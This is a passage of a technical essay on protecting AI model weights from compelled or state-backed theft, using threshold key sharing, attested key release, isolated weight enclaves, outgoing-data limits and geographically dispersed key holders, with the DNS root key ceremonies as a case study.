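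The earlier example can show how this works with ElGamal encryption, a public-key method based on powers. Suppose that an encrypted data key comes with the number 64, and that removing the encryption requires 64⁷ modulo 103, where 7 is the secret master key. Powers of 64 modulo 103 repeat after 17 steps, so the shares modulo 17 can serve as exponents. The first holder returns 64¹⁵ = 30, the second 64¹⁶ = 66 and the third 64¹⁰ = 100. The combiner uses the multipliers 3, −3 and 1 as powers and gets

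30³ × 66⁻³ × 100 = 34 (mod 103),

which is 64⁷. It can now unlock this data key, but it has not learned the number 7 and cannot unlock the next one. With numbers of realistic size, nobody should be able to work back from a partial result to the share behind it.

The combiner obtains the data key and can use it to decrypt one version of the weights. Desmedt and Slinko describe the combiner as trusted and argue that an organization needs one if the holders are rivals for the secret, since each holder would gain most by collecting the others' contributions and withholding her own. Employees guarding weights are probably not rivals in this way. The company still has to protect the combiner, because otherwise a state could wait for a legitimate decryption and take the result.

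Threshold decryption also works badly if every holder's device answers requests automatically. An engineer who can send requests to all five devices, or an administrator who can update their software, could then decrypt files alone. When people should decide whether an operation goes ahead, each holder needs to see which file the request concerns and personally press a button to approve it.

In some settings, it is useful that holders can refuse. Desmedt and Slinko compare a split key to an agreement to share power, in which the holders act as experts who judge a proposal and withhold their shares if they think the result will be harmful. Their examples include the Soviet Union, where any two of three top officials had to activate their nuclear suitcases to launch a missile. They consider it vital to hide who took part in such decisions. An AI developer has reason to want participation recorded,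 because after a theft it needs to know which holders cooperated. Every quorum recovers the same secret in Shamir's scheme, which leaves no record of who took part, so the company has to log participation separately.

### Creating a key that nobody has seen

In Shamir's original scheme, the dealer knows the whole key before splitting it into shares. A state that compels the dealer, or finds the laptop on which he made the shares, can get the key without help from anyone who holds a share. The company can destroy the laptop once the dealer has split the key, but it has to trust that nobody copied the key first.

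Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Each of the five holders picks a random number and splits it among all five by Shamir's method. Each holder then adds the five values she has received. The sum of five polynomials is another polynomial, and its constant term is the sum of the five numbers, so each holder has a valid share of a key that nobody has seen. If the numbers were 4, 9, 11, 2 and 15, the key would be 41, or 7 modulo 17. This works because holders can add secrets by adding their own shares, without exchanging messages, as Salman and colleagues explain.

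A practical version needs protection against cheating. Someone who waits to see what the others send might choose her own number to influence the result. Someone might also hand out shares that don't lie on one polynomial, so that the key works for some quorums and fails for others. During reconstruction, a single wrong value spoils the result. If the third holder in the example enters 11 instead of 10, the group recovers 8, and decryption fails with no sign of who was responsible. A state that cannot get the weights might order a holder to sabotage decryption this way.

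Verifiable secret sharing lets holders check their shares when they receive them. In a common version by the cryptographer Paul Feldman, the dealer publishes a disguised copy of each coefficient. In the example, these are 64⁷ = 34, 64³ = 9 and 64⁵ = 93, all modulo 103. The second holder calculates 64¹⁶ from her share and gets 66. She then calculates 34 × 9² × 93⁴ from the published numbers and also gets 66, so her share is correct. If the dealer had sent her any other share, the two results would differ. The secret is protected only as long as nobody can find the exponent 7 from the published 34. Finding it is easy with numbers this small but should be infeasible with large ones.

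All these protections depend on trustworthy software. If one engineer supplies the program that all five holders use to pick their random numbers, he can make those numbers predictable and work out the whole key, as a dealer could.

### Refreshing the shares

Key holders may keep their shares for years, which gives a patient government time to collect them. It might copy one share at an airport this year and obtain another from a former employee the next. The company can defeat this by replacing the shares from time to time without changing the key.

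To replace their shares without changing the secret, the holders jointly create shares of zero, the same way they would create a new key, and each adds the result to her old share. Suppose the random polynomial is 2*x* + 4*x*², which has no constant term. Its values at 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 3 and 8 modulo 17, so the shares 15, 16 and 10 become 4, 2 and 1. The new shares still give the secret, since 3·4 − 3·2 + 1 = 7. But a state that combines the first holder's old share with the other two new ones gets 3·15 − 3·2 + 1 = 40, which is 6 modulo 17, not 7.

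An old share becomes useless only if the holders delete their old copies. Three old shares from the same period still lie on the old polynomial, whose constant term is also 7, so forgotten backups of last year's phones could be enough to recover the key. A refresh also cannot help once a state has obtained three shares between two refreshes, because the key has not changed.

The same technique lets a company remove a holder. If officers detain one of the five, three of the others can share the key again among a new group that excludes her, and she can then truthfully say that her share no longer works. They need to do this before the state reaches two more holders, so the company should rehearse the procedure and decide beforehand who can start it.

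*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires designers to provide a mathematical proof of security against participants who actively break the rules, a technical argument for security against an attacker who chooses victims as the protocol runs, and a discussion of ways to recover from an attacker who moves from one participant to the next. The last two descriptions fit a state that chooses whom to detain next based on what it learned from the previous detainee.

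### Choosing the quorum

A larger quorum makes a key harder to steal and harder to use. Suppose that the company can reach each holder 90 percent of the time, and that there is a 5 percent chance that a state obtains any given holder's share in a year. Suppose also that these events are independent, so that what happens to one holder says nothing about the others. The chance that exactly *j* of *n* holders are available is then

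C(*n*, *j*) × 0.9*ʲ* × 0.1*ⁿ*⁻*ʲ*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. For a quorum of 3 of 5, the chance of reaching at least three is 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905, or 99.1 percent. The same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives a chance of 0.12 percent that the state obtains at least three shares.

| Quorum | Key usable | Key compromised in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 5% |
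| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.73% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 0.02% |

A quorum of 3 of 5 is better than a single holder against both theft and lockout. Requiring all five holders is safest against theft, but the company would be locked out two days in five. Moving from 3 of 5 to 4 of 7 reduces both risks further, but the company must find, equip and protect two more people.

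The figures for theft assume that the holders refresh their shares every year. Without refreshes, a 5 percent annual risk gives the state a 40 percent chance of having a particular holder's share after ten years, and about a 32 percent chance of having at least three of the five. Yearly refreshes reduce the chance of it getting three or more to about 1.2 percent over the same ten years.

Independence is a much more doubtful assumption. Suppose that each holder's risk is still 5 percent, but 2 percentage points of it come from one event that would expose all five at once, such as a raid on their shared office or a flaw in the company-issued phones they all use. The chance that the state gets the key rises from 0.12 percent to about 2 percent, or about 17 times higher. If all of the risk came from such events, the split key would be no safer than a single holder.

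A single event that compromised a quorum of holders together would outweigh all the risk in the original calculation, even if its chance were only one in 500. Once a company has a quorum of 3 of 5, it therefore gains more by separating the holders than by adding more. They need different equipment and, like approvers, different offices and managers. Placing them in different countries also means that different authorities have the power to detain them.

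The calculation also assumes that key holders are compelled at random, but a state would choose the three who are easiest to reach. A company should therefore count how many holders one government could detain in the same week. If it could detain three or more, the 0.12 percent figure is meaningless.

### Backup keys

A company that loses three of five shares loses the master key and every file it protects. Keeping a printed copy of the key in a safe guards against this, but it lets whoever can open the safe act without a quorum. A state will find it much easier to compel one person with a safe than three people with shares.

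Extra shares are a less obvious form of the same mistake. If the company makes five more shares on the same polynomial for five other people, the quorum changes from 3 of 5 to 3 of 10. With the same 5 percent risk for each person, the chance of compromise rises from 0.12 to 1.15 percent. The company would do better to encrypt a second copy of the data keys under a separate master key and split that key 3 of 5 among the second group. Three people from the same group would then have to give in, and the combined risk would be about 0.23 percent.

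HSMs can fail, so they need backups too. Manufacturers usually let customers copy keys in encrypted form to a second device. If one administrator can make that copy and load it into a device whose smartcards he controls, he can bypass the first device's quorum. The backup should require at least as many cardholders as the original, and so should any change to the set of cards.

Other bypasses do not require the master key. An engineer may have kept an unencrypted copy of the weights from before the scheme, or a server may store a data key on disk to restart quickly. The company can look for these bypasses by asking a team to get the weights without contacting any key holder. If the team succeeds, the state could do the same by compelling any engineer with the team's access.

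### NIST's threshold programme in 2026

HSMs and Shamir's scheme are old technology, but threshold cryptography has no general NIST standard yet. So far NIST has published reports on it, draft notes on signatures, a roadmap and, in January 2026, a call for proposals by Brandão and Peralta. Teams are to submit designs in which several parties jointly sign, decrypt or generate keys, with open-source code and performance measurements. The call has one class for methods that NIST has already specified and another for other methods that may be easier to divide.

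Teams first had to present a preview of their plans. NIST received 60 previews in three rounds, and the last talks took place on 13 October. Complete submissions were originally due on 19 October, but by late November NIST had still not confirmed a new deadline. After that deadline, it planned to hold a period of public analysis and publish a first report around 2027, which may recommend further work instead of a standard.

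About two-thirds of the previews involve signatures, which a developer could use to require several people to approve a software release. Only seven fall in the categories for public-key encryption, which is needed to unwrap a data key by threshold decryption. They include Adamas and Amber, which rely on mathematical structures called lattices, and a threshold version of HQC, a method that NIST intends to standardize. Three more divide symmetric operations, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. Two of the three cover AES, so holders could unwrap a data key without any public-key method. The previews also include candidates for distributed key generation and verifiable sharing.

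A developer that wants threshold decryption now must therefore choose a design NIST has not evaluated. An HSM with a smartcard quorum is easier to buy and audit, but it keeps the whole key in one device.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both brought forward their plans to switch their own systems to those standards to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier.

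The American government had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the same switch and to look for several unapproved methods. Cryptographers have since tried to infer from the NSA's guidance what is broken.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie much everyday public-key cryptography, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks RSA, an older method, and the larger curve P-384 might be usable for a while. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin draws a similar conclusion in his SMBlog post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring large numbers.

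Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, so he would expect the same list with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the agency usually recommends only one method of each kind, so leaving a method out doesn't mean it is insecure. The public evidence is not enough to determine which curves are affected. A developer designing a key system now can avoid all of them, since using a broken curve would be much worse than avoiding a sound one.

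Shamir's scheme does not depend on any of this. Two shares of a 3-of-5 key leave every value of the key possible, so no mathematical discovery would let someone with only those two shares work out the key. AES, which can encrypt both the weights and the data keys, is not a public-key method, and nothing in the announcement suggests a problem with it. A developer that splits a master key with Shamir's scheme and wraps the data keys with AES has no public-key step in the core of its design.

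Threshold ElGamal decryption on elliptic curves is vulnerable to anyone who can compute discrete logarithms, because they can calculate the master key from public information without the key holders. The threshold versions of the common elliptic-curve signatures, which account for many of the proposals to NIST, have the same weakness. So does Feldman's check, because the dealer publishes the secret in a form that such an attacker could reverse. Some lattice designs among the new proposals differ from NIST's post-quantum standards, so the companies' assurance about those standards does not automatically extend to them.

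An HSM may also rely on elliptic curves to check its software updates or recognize a smartcard. The links that carry shares to the holders may use them too, which is more worrying because an attacker can record the traffic now and decrypt it later. If a company once sent all five shares over such links, a state that recorded three of the shares could eventually rebuild the master key, and refreshing the shares later would not prevent this. The company should then create a new master key and new data keys, re-encrypt the weights, and deliver the new shares in person or over post-quantum links.

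Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable public-key methods by 2035 but would still permit hybrids, which combine an old and a new method and stay secure as long as either one does. A developer could protect a data key in a similar way, encrypting it first with an AES key split by Shamir's method and then with a threshold public-key scheme. An attacker who broke the public-key layer would still need a quorum of Shamir shares. The holders would have to take part twice for each decryption, a small burden if they open the weights only a few times a year.

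## Protecting weights while a model is running

A split key protects weights in storage, but a running model needs them in readable form. To answer a question, a chip multiplies numbers derived from the user's text by the weights, so the weights have to be in its memory. Some cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes them as too immature for the scale and speed of modern AI.

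If a company serves a model from 1,000 machines and each restarts once a month, machines will need the key about 33 times a day, often at night. A quorum cannot practically meet that often, so software has to hand out the key automatically. Control over the weights then passes from the key holders to whoever decides which machines and programs receive the key.

### How attested key release works

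Confidential computing lets a program run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a machine whose memory even the machine's own operating system cannot read. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software it is running. A separate key service holds the master key and checks this statement before it releases a data key. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a restart goes roughly as follows:

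1. During a *measured boot*, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. It combines each new fingerprint *m* with the value *r* already in a register, and replaces *r* with *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. Software can add to this record but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so an altered program cannot erase its own trace.
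2. The program in the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report that contains the fingerprints and the public key.
3. The key service verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with its *release policy*, the list of software and hardware that may receive the key.
4. If the report passes, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back. Other software on the machine relays the message but cannot read it.
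5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for this protected session only after the attestation checks succeed.

An engineer whom an officer forces to log in to one of these machines can restart it and copy its disk, but the disk holds only encrypted weights. If she runs a program of her own, its fingerprint won't match the policy, so the key service won't give it the key. The state would have a better chance if it compelled someone who can change the policy or the approved program.

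*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chipmaker's version of the technology, explains that attestation proves which code a machine loaded, not that the code is correct. A program on the approved list with a hidden line that sends the weights elsewhere would pass every step.

### Where the quorum belongs

The key holders can't approve each restart, but they can approve the release policy and the code it allows, which together determine the restart's outcome.

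Pattern Labs and Anthropic show how one person who controls the policy can decrypt the weights. The most convenient place for the master key is the cloud provider's key service, in an account that belongs to the developer. Anyone who takes over the administrator's login can then find the encrypted weights, edit the policy to give themselves permission to decrypt, and bypass the TEE. A state that compels the administrator can do the same. The key service should therefore accept a new policy only if, say, three of five key holders have signed it, and the administrator must not be able to switch this rule off.

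The developer can run the key service on its own machine, which removes the dependence on a cloud account. But it then has to build the service securely and check attestation reports correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult, and someone has to administer the machine. The developer can also run the key service inside a TEE, so that the key never exists outside one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. Running the service in a TEE is awkward in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key disappears when the service stops. The developer then needs a backup of the key, protected by its own quorum.

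A developer could also split the key service among five servers, each run by a different team. Each server would hold one share of the master key and check every report against its own copy of the policy. A restarting machine would need partial results from three of the servers, so an administrator who rewrote the policy on one server would gain only one partial result. Restarts would still not have to wait for a person's approval.

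For models that few people use, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs the weights. A compelled engineer would then have no key service to query for most of the year, but this isn't an option for a model that customers use all day.

Approving the code takes more work than approving the policy, because signers must check that the compiled program the machine runs matches the source code they have read. Whoever controls the compiling computer could add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Each signer can then compile the program on her own computer and check that its fingerprint matches that of the file she is asked to approve. The build tools also need checking, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk which showed that developers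 were downloading the tools for one kind of TEE over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

This is feasible partly because the program can be small. It only has to load and run a model, so the same program can serve many models and may rarely change. A quorum might meet every few weeks to sign a new version. It should also remove old versions from the list, since an engineer under orders could otherwise start one with a known flaw. A single person can safely have the power to remove a version, because the worst she could do is interrupt the service. But removal does not affect machines that already have the key in memory, so the company has to restart those as well.

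None of this helps if readable copies exist elsewhere. Developers usually train a model outside a TEE and encrypt the weights afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise either destroying the unencrypted files once the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside a TEE so that even the developer's own staff can't read the weights.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also calls for isolating the network and the building. Every system that needs direct access to the most capable models goes into a *weight enclave*, an isolated network for training, running, fine-tuning or studying the internals of a model. A wider SL5 network surrounds the enclaves and also has no connection to the outside world. Researchers work in this wider network, as do AI systems that write and run experiments.

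The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves and allows only tested and signed code, so an engineer has no command line on any machine that holds the weights. An officer sitting beside her could force her to query the model but not to open the weights file.

Each weight enclave must fit in one physical facility. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network, and anything too large for the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted drives. A state could seize a drive from a courier, but it could not read the contents if the drive's data key were available only to an attested machine at the destination.

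The rule makes it much harder for developers to train one model across several data centres, which normally exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible, and list the problem among their main open questions. They speculate that some kinds of training could work if couriers carried updates between sites once a day.

The design suits a model that a developer uses internally. The draft's main example is a company close to automating its own AI research. A model that answers the public can't be fully isolated because it needs an outside connection, but its developer can still use signed code and limit outgoing data.

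### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who gets past every other control still has to copy the weights off the developer's servers. The forum post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that, because weights are so large, a developer might be able to limit outgoing data tightly enough to stop even an attacker with complete control of the servers from getting the model out, while still sending customers their answers.

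One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, so transferring it at 1 MB/s takes 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 17 minutes |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days |

At 1 GB/s, an engineer could send out the model in under an hour. At 100 kB/s, it would take almost four months, and a state would have to keep her cooperating and the company from noticing for that whole time. The copy also has to share the connection with ordinary traffic. If that traffic uses 80 percent of a 100 kB/s limit, the copy takes about 19 months. Sending it faster would displace answers to users, who would complain.

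Storing each weight with a quarter as many bits makes a model somewhat worse but reduces the time needed to copy it out from 116 days to 29. If ten sites hold the same model and each has its own limit, a thief with access to all of them can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 11.6 days. A company should therefore set a single limit for the model across all sites. It could also cap the total amount that may ever leave, which would stop a thief no matter how slowly they copied the file.

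Popular models need a looser limit. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a service that produces a million tokens a second sends out about 4 MB/s. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in less than three days. Thiergart and colleagues say the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that otherwise a developer needs different controls. They suggest reducing the outputs inside the enclave, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or by sending a summary of results instead of the raw data. They have not yet decided what the limits should be.

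The draft calls for hardware to enforce the limit. An administrator can be forced to change a limit that exists only as a software setting. Replacing or bypassing a physical device requires entering a secure area, where the draft requires two people.

A bandwidth limit does not protect keys, because a 32-byte data key takes only a third of a millisecond to send at 100 kB/s. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow encrypted weights to be kept in ordinary cloud storage, on the assumption that they are useless without the key. If a state has already copied the encrypted file from there, it needs only the key. A developer that relies on slow connections should therefore keep the encrypted files behind them too.

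### How far Anthropic has got

When Anthropic announced its preliminary limits on outbound data in May 2025, it described a system that detects unusual bandwidth use and blocks suspicious traffic. To build it, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect and respond to intrusions. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed only that the limits made copying multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". It also had technical controls to stop anyone writing weights to cloud storage outside its perimeter. Anthropic listed the limits again in August, but it has not published the rate it allows.

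Anthropic is also moving towards isolation, after some hesitation. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its security plans, shows that in February the company was considering a study of confidential computing for the whole life of a model, from research onwards. It was also considering a trial of the central restriction of a weight enclave, in which even its own researchers would use models only through an interface, without access to the raw weights. It chose two other projects instead, including a small simulation of work under extreme security. In May it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

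By October, Anthropic was more optimistic. On the 19th, it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026) that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to deploy systems that run models in isolated environments "in the near future", and had begun putting the necessary controls into production. It had not concentrated on corresponding physical security. On the same day, it added goals for the security of the machines themselves and the physical security of data centres, because it is building more data centres of its own. The target date for these improvements is 1 July 2027.

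### What current accelerators lack

Confidential computing began with ordinary processors and later reached accelerators, the specialized chips, mostly GPUs, that do the calculations for AI models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the link between Nvidia's H100 GPU and the main processor was encrypted, but the GPU's own memory and the direct connections between GPUs were not protected. This was a serious gap because a large model has to be spread over many GPUs. According to the paper, Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, encrypts the memory and the connections.

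Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell still relies on a TEE in the main processor for its memory isolation and its checks on code. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, explains that the protected virtual machine on the processor handles the sensitive data before the GPU does and has full power to configure the GPU. Someone who breaks the processor's TEE can therefore get at the weights without attacking the GPU. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that can block access from the rest of the machine, whatever its software does, and that identify each other directly before exchanging data.

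Another gap is that a hostile machine could arrange permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights, even if the accelerator checks that each small operation carries a valid signature. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. The accelerator could check the whole sequence of tasks, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, developers could combine operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks cannot leak data, which would not require a new chip but might complicate the software. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either remedy would work for ordinary training and research.

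Developers cannot fix most of this themselves, because chipmakers have to include such features before they finalize a design, years before the chip reaches a data centre.

### Physical attacks and a state inside the data centre

In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extracted secrets from TEEs using physical access to the machines. In some cases the TEE.fail researchers recovered the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) traces both attacks to the way current processors encrypt their memory. A software update cannot fix this because the encryption hardware inside the processor has to change.

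Someone who steals a chip's signing key can undermine attested key release by signing a false report that an approved program is running in a TEE, when his own program is running outside one. The key service would find a valid signature and the right fingerprints, and send him the data key. If the policy accepts any genuine chip from a given manufacturer, the state doesn't even need one of the developer's machines. It can buy the same kind of chip and attack it in its own laboratory. The policy should therefore accept only individual chips that the company recorded when it installed them in a guarded building.

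Chipmakers regard these attacks as outside what they promised to prevent. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the technology assumes whoever physically hosts the machine will not attack the hardware, and that the recent results confirm the decision to leave such attacks out of its scope. A cloud company usually both operates the software and owns the building. Confidential computing protects a customer from the company as operator of the software, but the customer must still trust it as owner of the building.

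*TEE Anchor* describes this division as somewhat reassuring, since an attacker who cannot reach a machine cannot mount these attacks, and cloud data centres are well guarded. But guards offer little protection against a government with authority over the site. Officers who can order the owner to open the door can get time alone with a running machine, without needing an engineer, approver or key holder. RAND's conditions for confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, which the commercial products exclude.

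The developer can make such a visit harder to exploit. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that detect tampering and perhaps erase their secrets in response. The key service could also withhold keys from any machine that goes offline unexpectedly until two employees have inspected it. But a state that controls the building may also control the inspectors, so it is more reliable not to run the most valuable models there.

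A state might one day forge attestation reports without entering any building. According to the primer, AMD's processors sign their attestations using the elliptic curve P-384, and it is unclear whether the weaknesses announced on 5 December extend to it. If they do, anyone able to forge the signature could impersonate an approved machine. A developer acting alone cannot replace the signing method, because the chip produces the signature.

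### Dividing the model itself

In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues proposed giving different parts of a neural network to different parties, who would have to cooperate to train or use it. A state that seized one party's machines would have only part of the weights.

A party that holds only some of a model's weights could retrain the rest. Martic and colleagues measured how much training it took to restore a model's performance when some of its parameters were missing, using models for image recognition and video games. The game-playing models were harder to restore. The difficulty depended less on how many parameters were missing than on their type and position in the network, so a party with half the weights would not necessarily need half the original training to restore the model. They concluded that splitting might be feasible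 in some settings where training is very expensive. The models they tested were tiny by today's standards, so the result is only weak evidence of how hard it would be to restore a large language model.

Splitting is also slow over long distances. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every part of the network before the next can start. If the parts are on different continents and a round trip takes a tenth of a second, each conversation is limited to at most ten tokens a second. The service stops whenever one party is offline or refuses to take part.

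Secure multi-party computation gives stronger protection but is much slower. Each party holds a share of every weight, much as in Shamir's scheme, and the parties calculate on the shares without ever seeing the weights. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues ran a language model with seven billion weights this way, and it needed about five minutes for each token. At that speed, a 750-word answer would take about three and a half days.

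## Placing key holders in different countries

Dividing the key to a model's stored weights between countries does not slow the model's answers, as dividing the model itself would. The key holders act only a few times a year, when someone needs to unlock a stored copy or approve a new release policy. A state that compels one holder must still get the other shares from places where its police have no authority. How much this helps depends on how many holders each state can compel.

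### The placement rule

Let *c*ⱼ be the number of holders that state *j* can reach. A key with a quorum of *k* of *n* should meet two conditions for every state:

- **Secrecy:** *c*ⱼ ≤ *k* − 1, so that no state can gather a quorum.
- **Continued use:** *n* − *c*ⱼ ≥ *k*, so that the remaining holders can still use the key if a state detains everyone it can reach.

States may also cooperate. Suppose that *m* states can each reach *c* holders, with no overlap, so that *n* = *mc*. Any *t* of these states acting together reach *tc* holders. Secrecy then requires *k* ≥ *tc* + 1, and continued use requires *mc* − *tc* ≥ *k*. Together these give

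*mc* ≥ *tc* + *k* ≥ 2*tc* + 1,

so *m* must be greater than 2*t*. Withstanding any one state takes at least three states, and withstanding any two takes at least five. In general 2*t* + 1 states are also enough, because a quorum of *tc* + 1 then meets both conditions. A company that cared only about secrecy could manage with *t* + 1 states by requiring every holder to take part, but any one state could then lock it out.

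Suppose an American developer chooses a quorum of 4 of 7 and places three holders in the US, two in the UK and two in Japan.

| Situation | Holders within reach | Holders left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is at home | US: 3 | 4 | Passes |
| One UK holder visits the US | US: 4 | 3 | Fails both conditions |
| Everyone is at home, but the US and UK cooperate | US and UK: 5 | 2 | Fails both conditions |

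The arrangement passes with no margin, so one holder's trip to a conference in California would break it. Raising the quorum to 5 of 7 would keep the key secret during the visit, but the US could then lock the company out even with everyone at home, because only four holders would be outside its reach. The company would do better to place each of the seven holders in a different country. A quorum of 4 of 7 would then withstand any three cooperating states, and would still hold if two holders visited the same country at once.

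### Who counts as within reach

A holder can be within reach of several states, so the counts may add up to more than *n*. The country where she lives has the most direct power over her, since its police can arrest her and take the device that stores her share. Her country of citizenship may also have power over her while she lives elsewhere. American courts, for example, can subpoena a US citizen abroad and punish her for contempt if she ignores the subpoena. If one of the two holders in Japan is an American citizen, the US can reach four holders, and the arrangement fails even if no holder travels.

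Where a key holder's relatives live also matters, because a state can threaten them instead of the holder. An engineer who emigrated 20 years ago may still have parents in the country she left, and its government may be able to pressure her more effectively through them than through any legal order. Travel also exposes her to the government of every country she visits, and sometimes of one she only planned to fly over. In May 2021, Belarus forced an airliner flying from Athens to Vilnius to land in Minsk, where police arrested a journalist on board.

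A company has to ask its key holders about their citizenships, close relatives and travel plans, and recount how many holders each country could pressure whenever any of these changes. A holder with ties to two countries should count towards both. The company should restrict access to the answers, because they would help a state decide whom to pressure.

The company also has to judge which states would cooperate with each other. The US and the UK share intelligence closely, and Japan is a US ally, so the three may not act independently in a case that the US government considers important. A holder in a country on bad terms with the US would be more independent. That country might well want the weights for itself, but it could learn nothing from one share, and the most it could do alone is withhold that share.

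### The internet's root key

The best-documented key with holders in many countries is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of machines. The DNSSEC extension adds signatures that let computers detect forged answers, and the root key signs at the top of that system. ICANN, a non-profit based in Los Angeles, manages the key through its IANA department and keeps it in HSMs at two American facilities, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

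IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part before an HSM can use the key. Each facility has its own seven officers, and none of them may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. About four times a year, at least three officers normally travel to one of the facilities for a ceremony where the HSM signs enough material for the next three months. Another seven people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and recovering that key takes five of the seven shares.

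IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists all these people with country codes. The seven officers for Culpeper all have different codes, as do the seven for El Segundo. Judging by the codes alone, no two states could gather a quorum at either facility, and if four states blocked their officers, the other three could still act. The recovery holders include two Americans, the most the rule allows when five of seven holders are needed. If the US blocked its two and China blocked its one, only four of the required five would be left.

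However, country codes are a poor measure of a government's reach over officers. In April 2020, only two of the seven Culpeper officers had an American code, but three were based in the US, according to ICANN's *Minutes* (2020). Three officers are a quorum, so Culpeper failed the secrecy condition even though it appeared to pass based on the listed codes.

The equipment's location is a bigger problem. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), an officer takes home only a metal key to a deposit box in a safe at the facility. The box contains the smartcard that counts towards the quorum. If an officer's key is unavailable, staff force the box open. The cards all have the same PIN, which IANA publishes, and each facility must store everything needed to activate its HSMs. American authorities who controlled the building could therefore probably have a locksmith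 open the boxes and use the root key without any of the 14 officers.

ICANN's board described dispersing roles as a way to reduce the risk of collusion, and it probably does that well. It protects much less against the country where the equipment is located. An AI developer would have the same weakness if its foreign key holders held only the keys to a safe in California.

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, a lock failed while staff were replacing it, and one of the two safes would not open. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the officers, a locksmith who expected to need a few hours spent two days drilling. Three officers, exactly the number required, were able to stay on, and the ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February. IANA (2020) had worried that the officers might have to fly home before the ceremony could be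 finished.

Two months later, pandemic travel restrictions kept most of the officers away. ICANN's board approved four options, in order of preference: hold the ceremony as planned, hold it with only the three officers based in the US, hold it with staff alone, or stop signing the root. ICANN used staff alone. Officers sent their deposit-box keys to different employees in the Los Angeles area, and on 23 April seven people carried out the ceremony, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. They produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

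When IANA suggested in March that it might use the officers' credentials without them, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would destroy confidence in the system of outside representatives. ICANN kept an external auditor and streamed the event live. Its decision was reasonable, since the board expected widespread DNS failures from July if nobody signed. Still, with the officers' consent, control that had been spread over many countries passed to one group of employees in one city. A state that can close its borders might be able to force the same change on an AI developer. The developer can adopt a stricter rule, because leaving an archived model locked for three months does far less damage than a DNS failure.

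ICANN otherwise has a good record. IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions for the root key, covering the period to November 2025. But these audits test whether staff followed the procedures, so they provide little evidence of how well the procedures would withstand an order from the American government.

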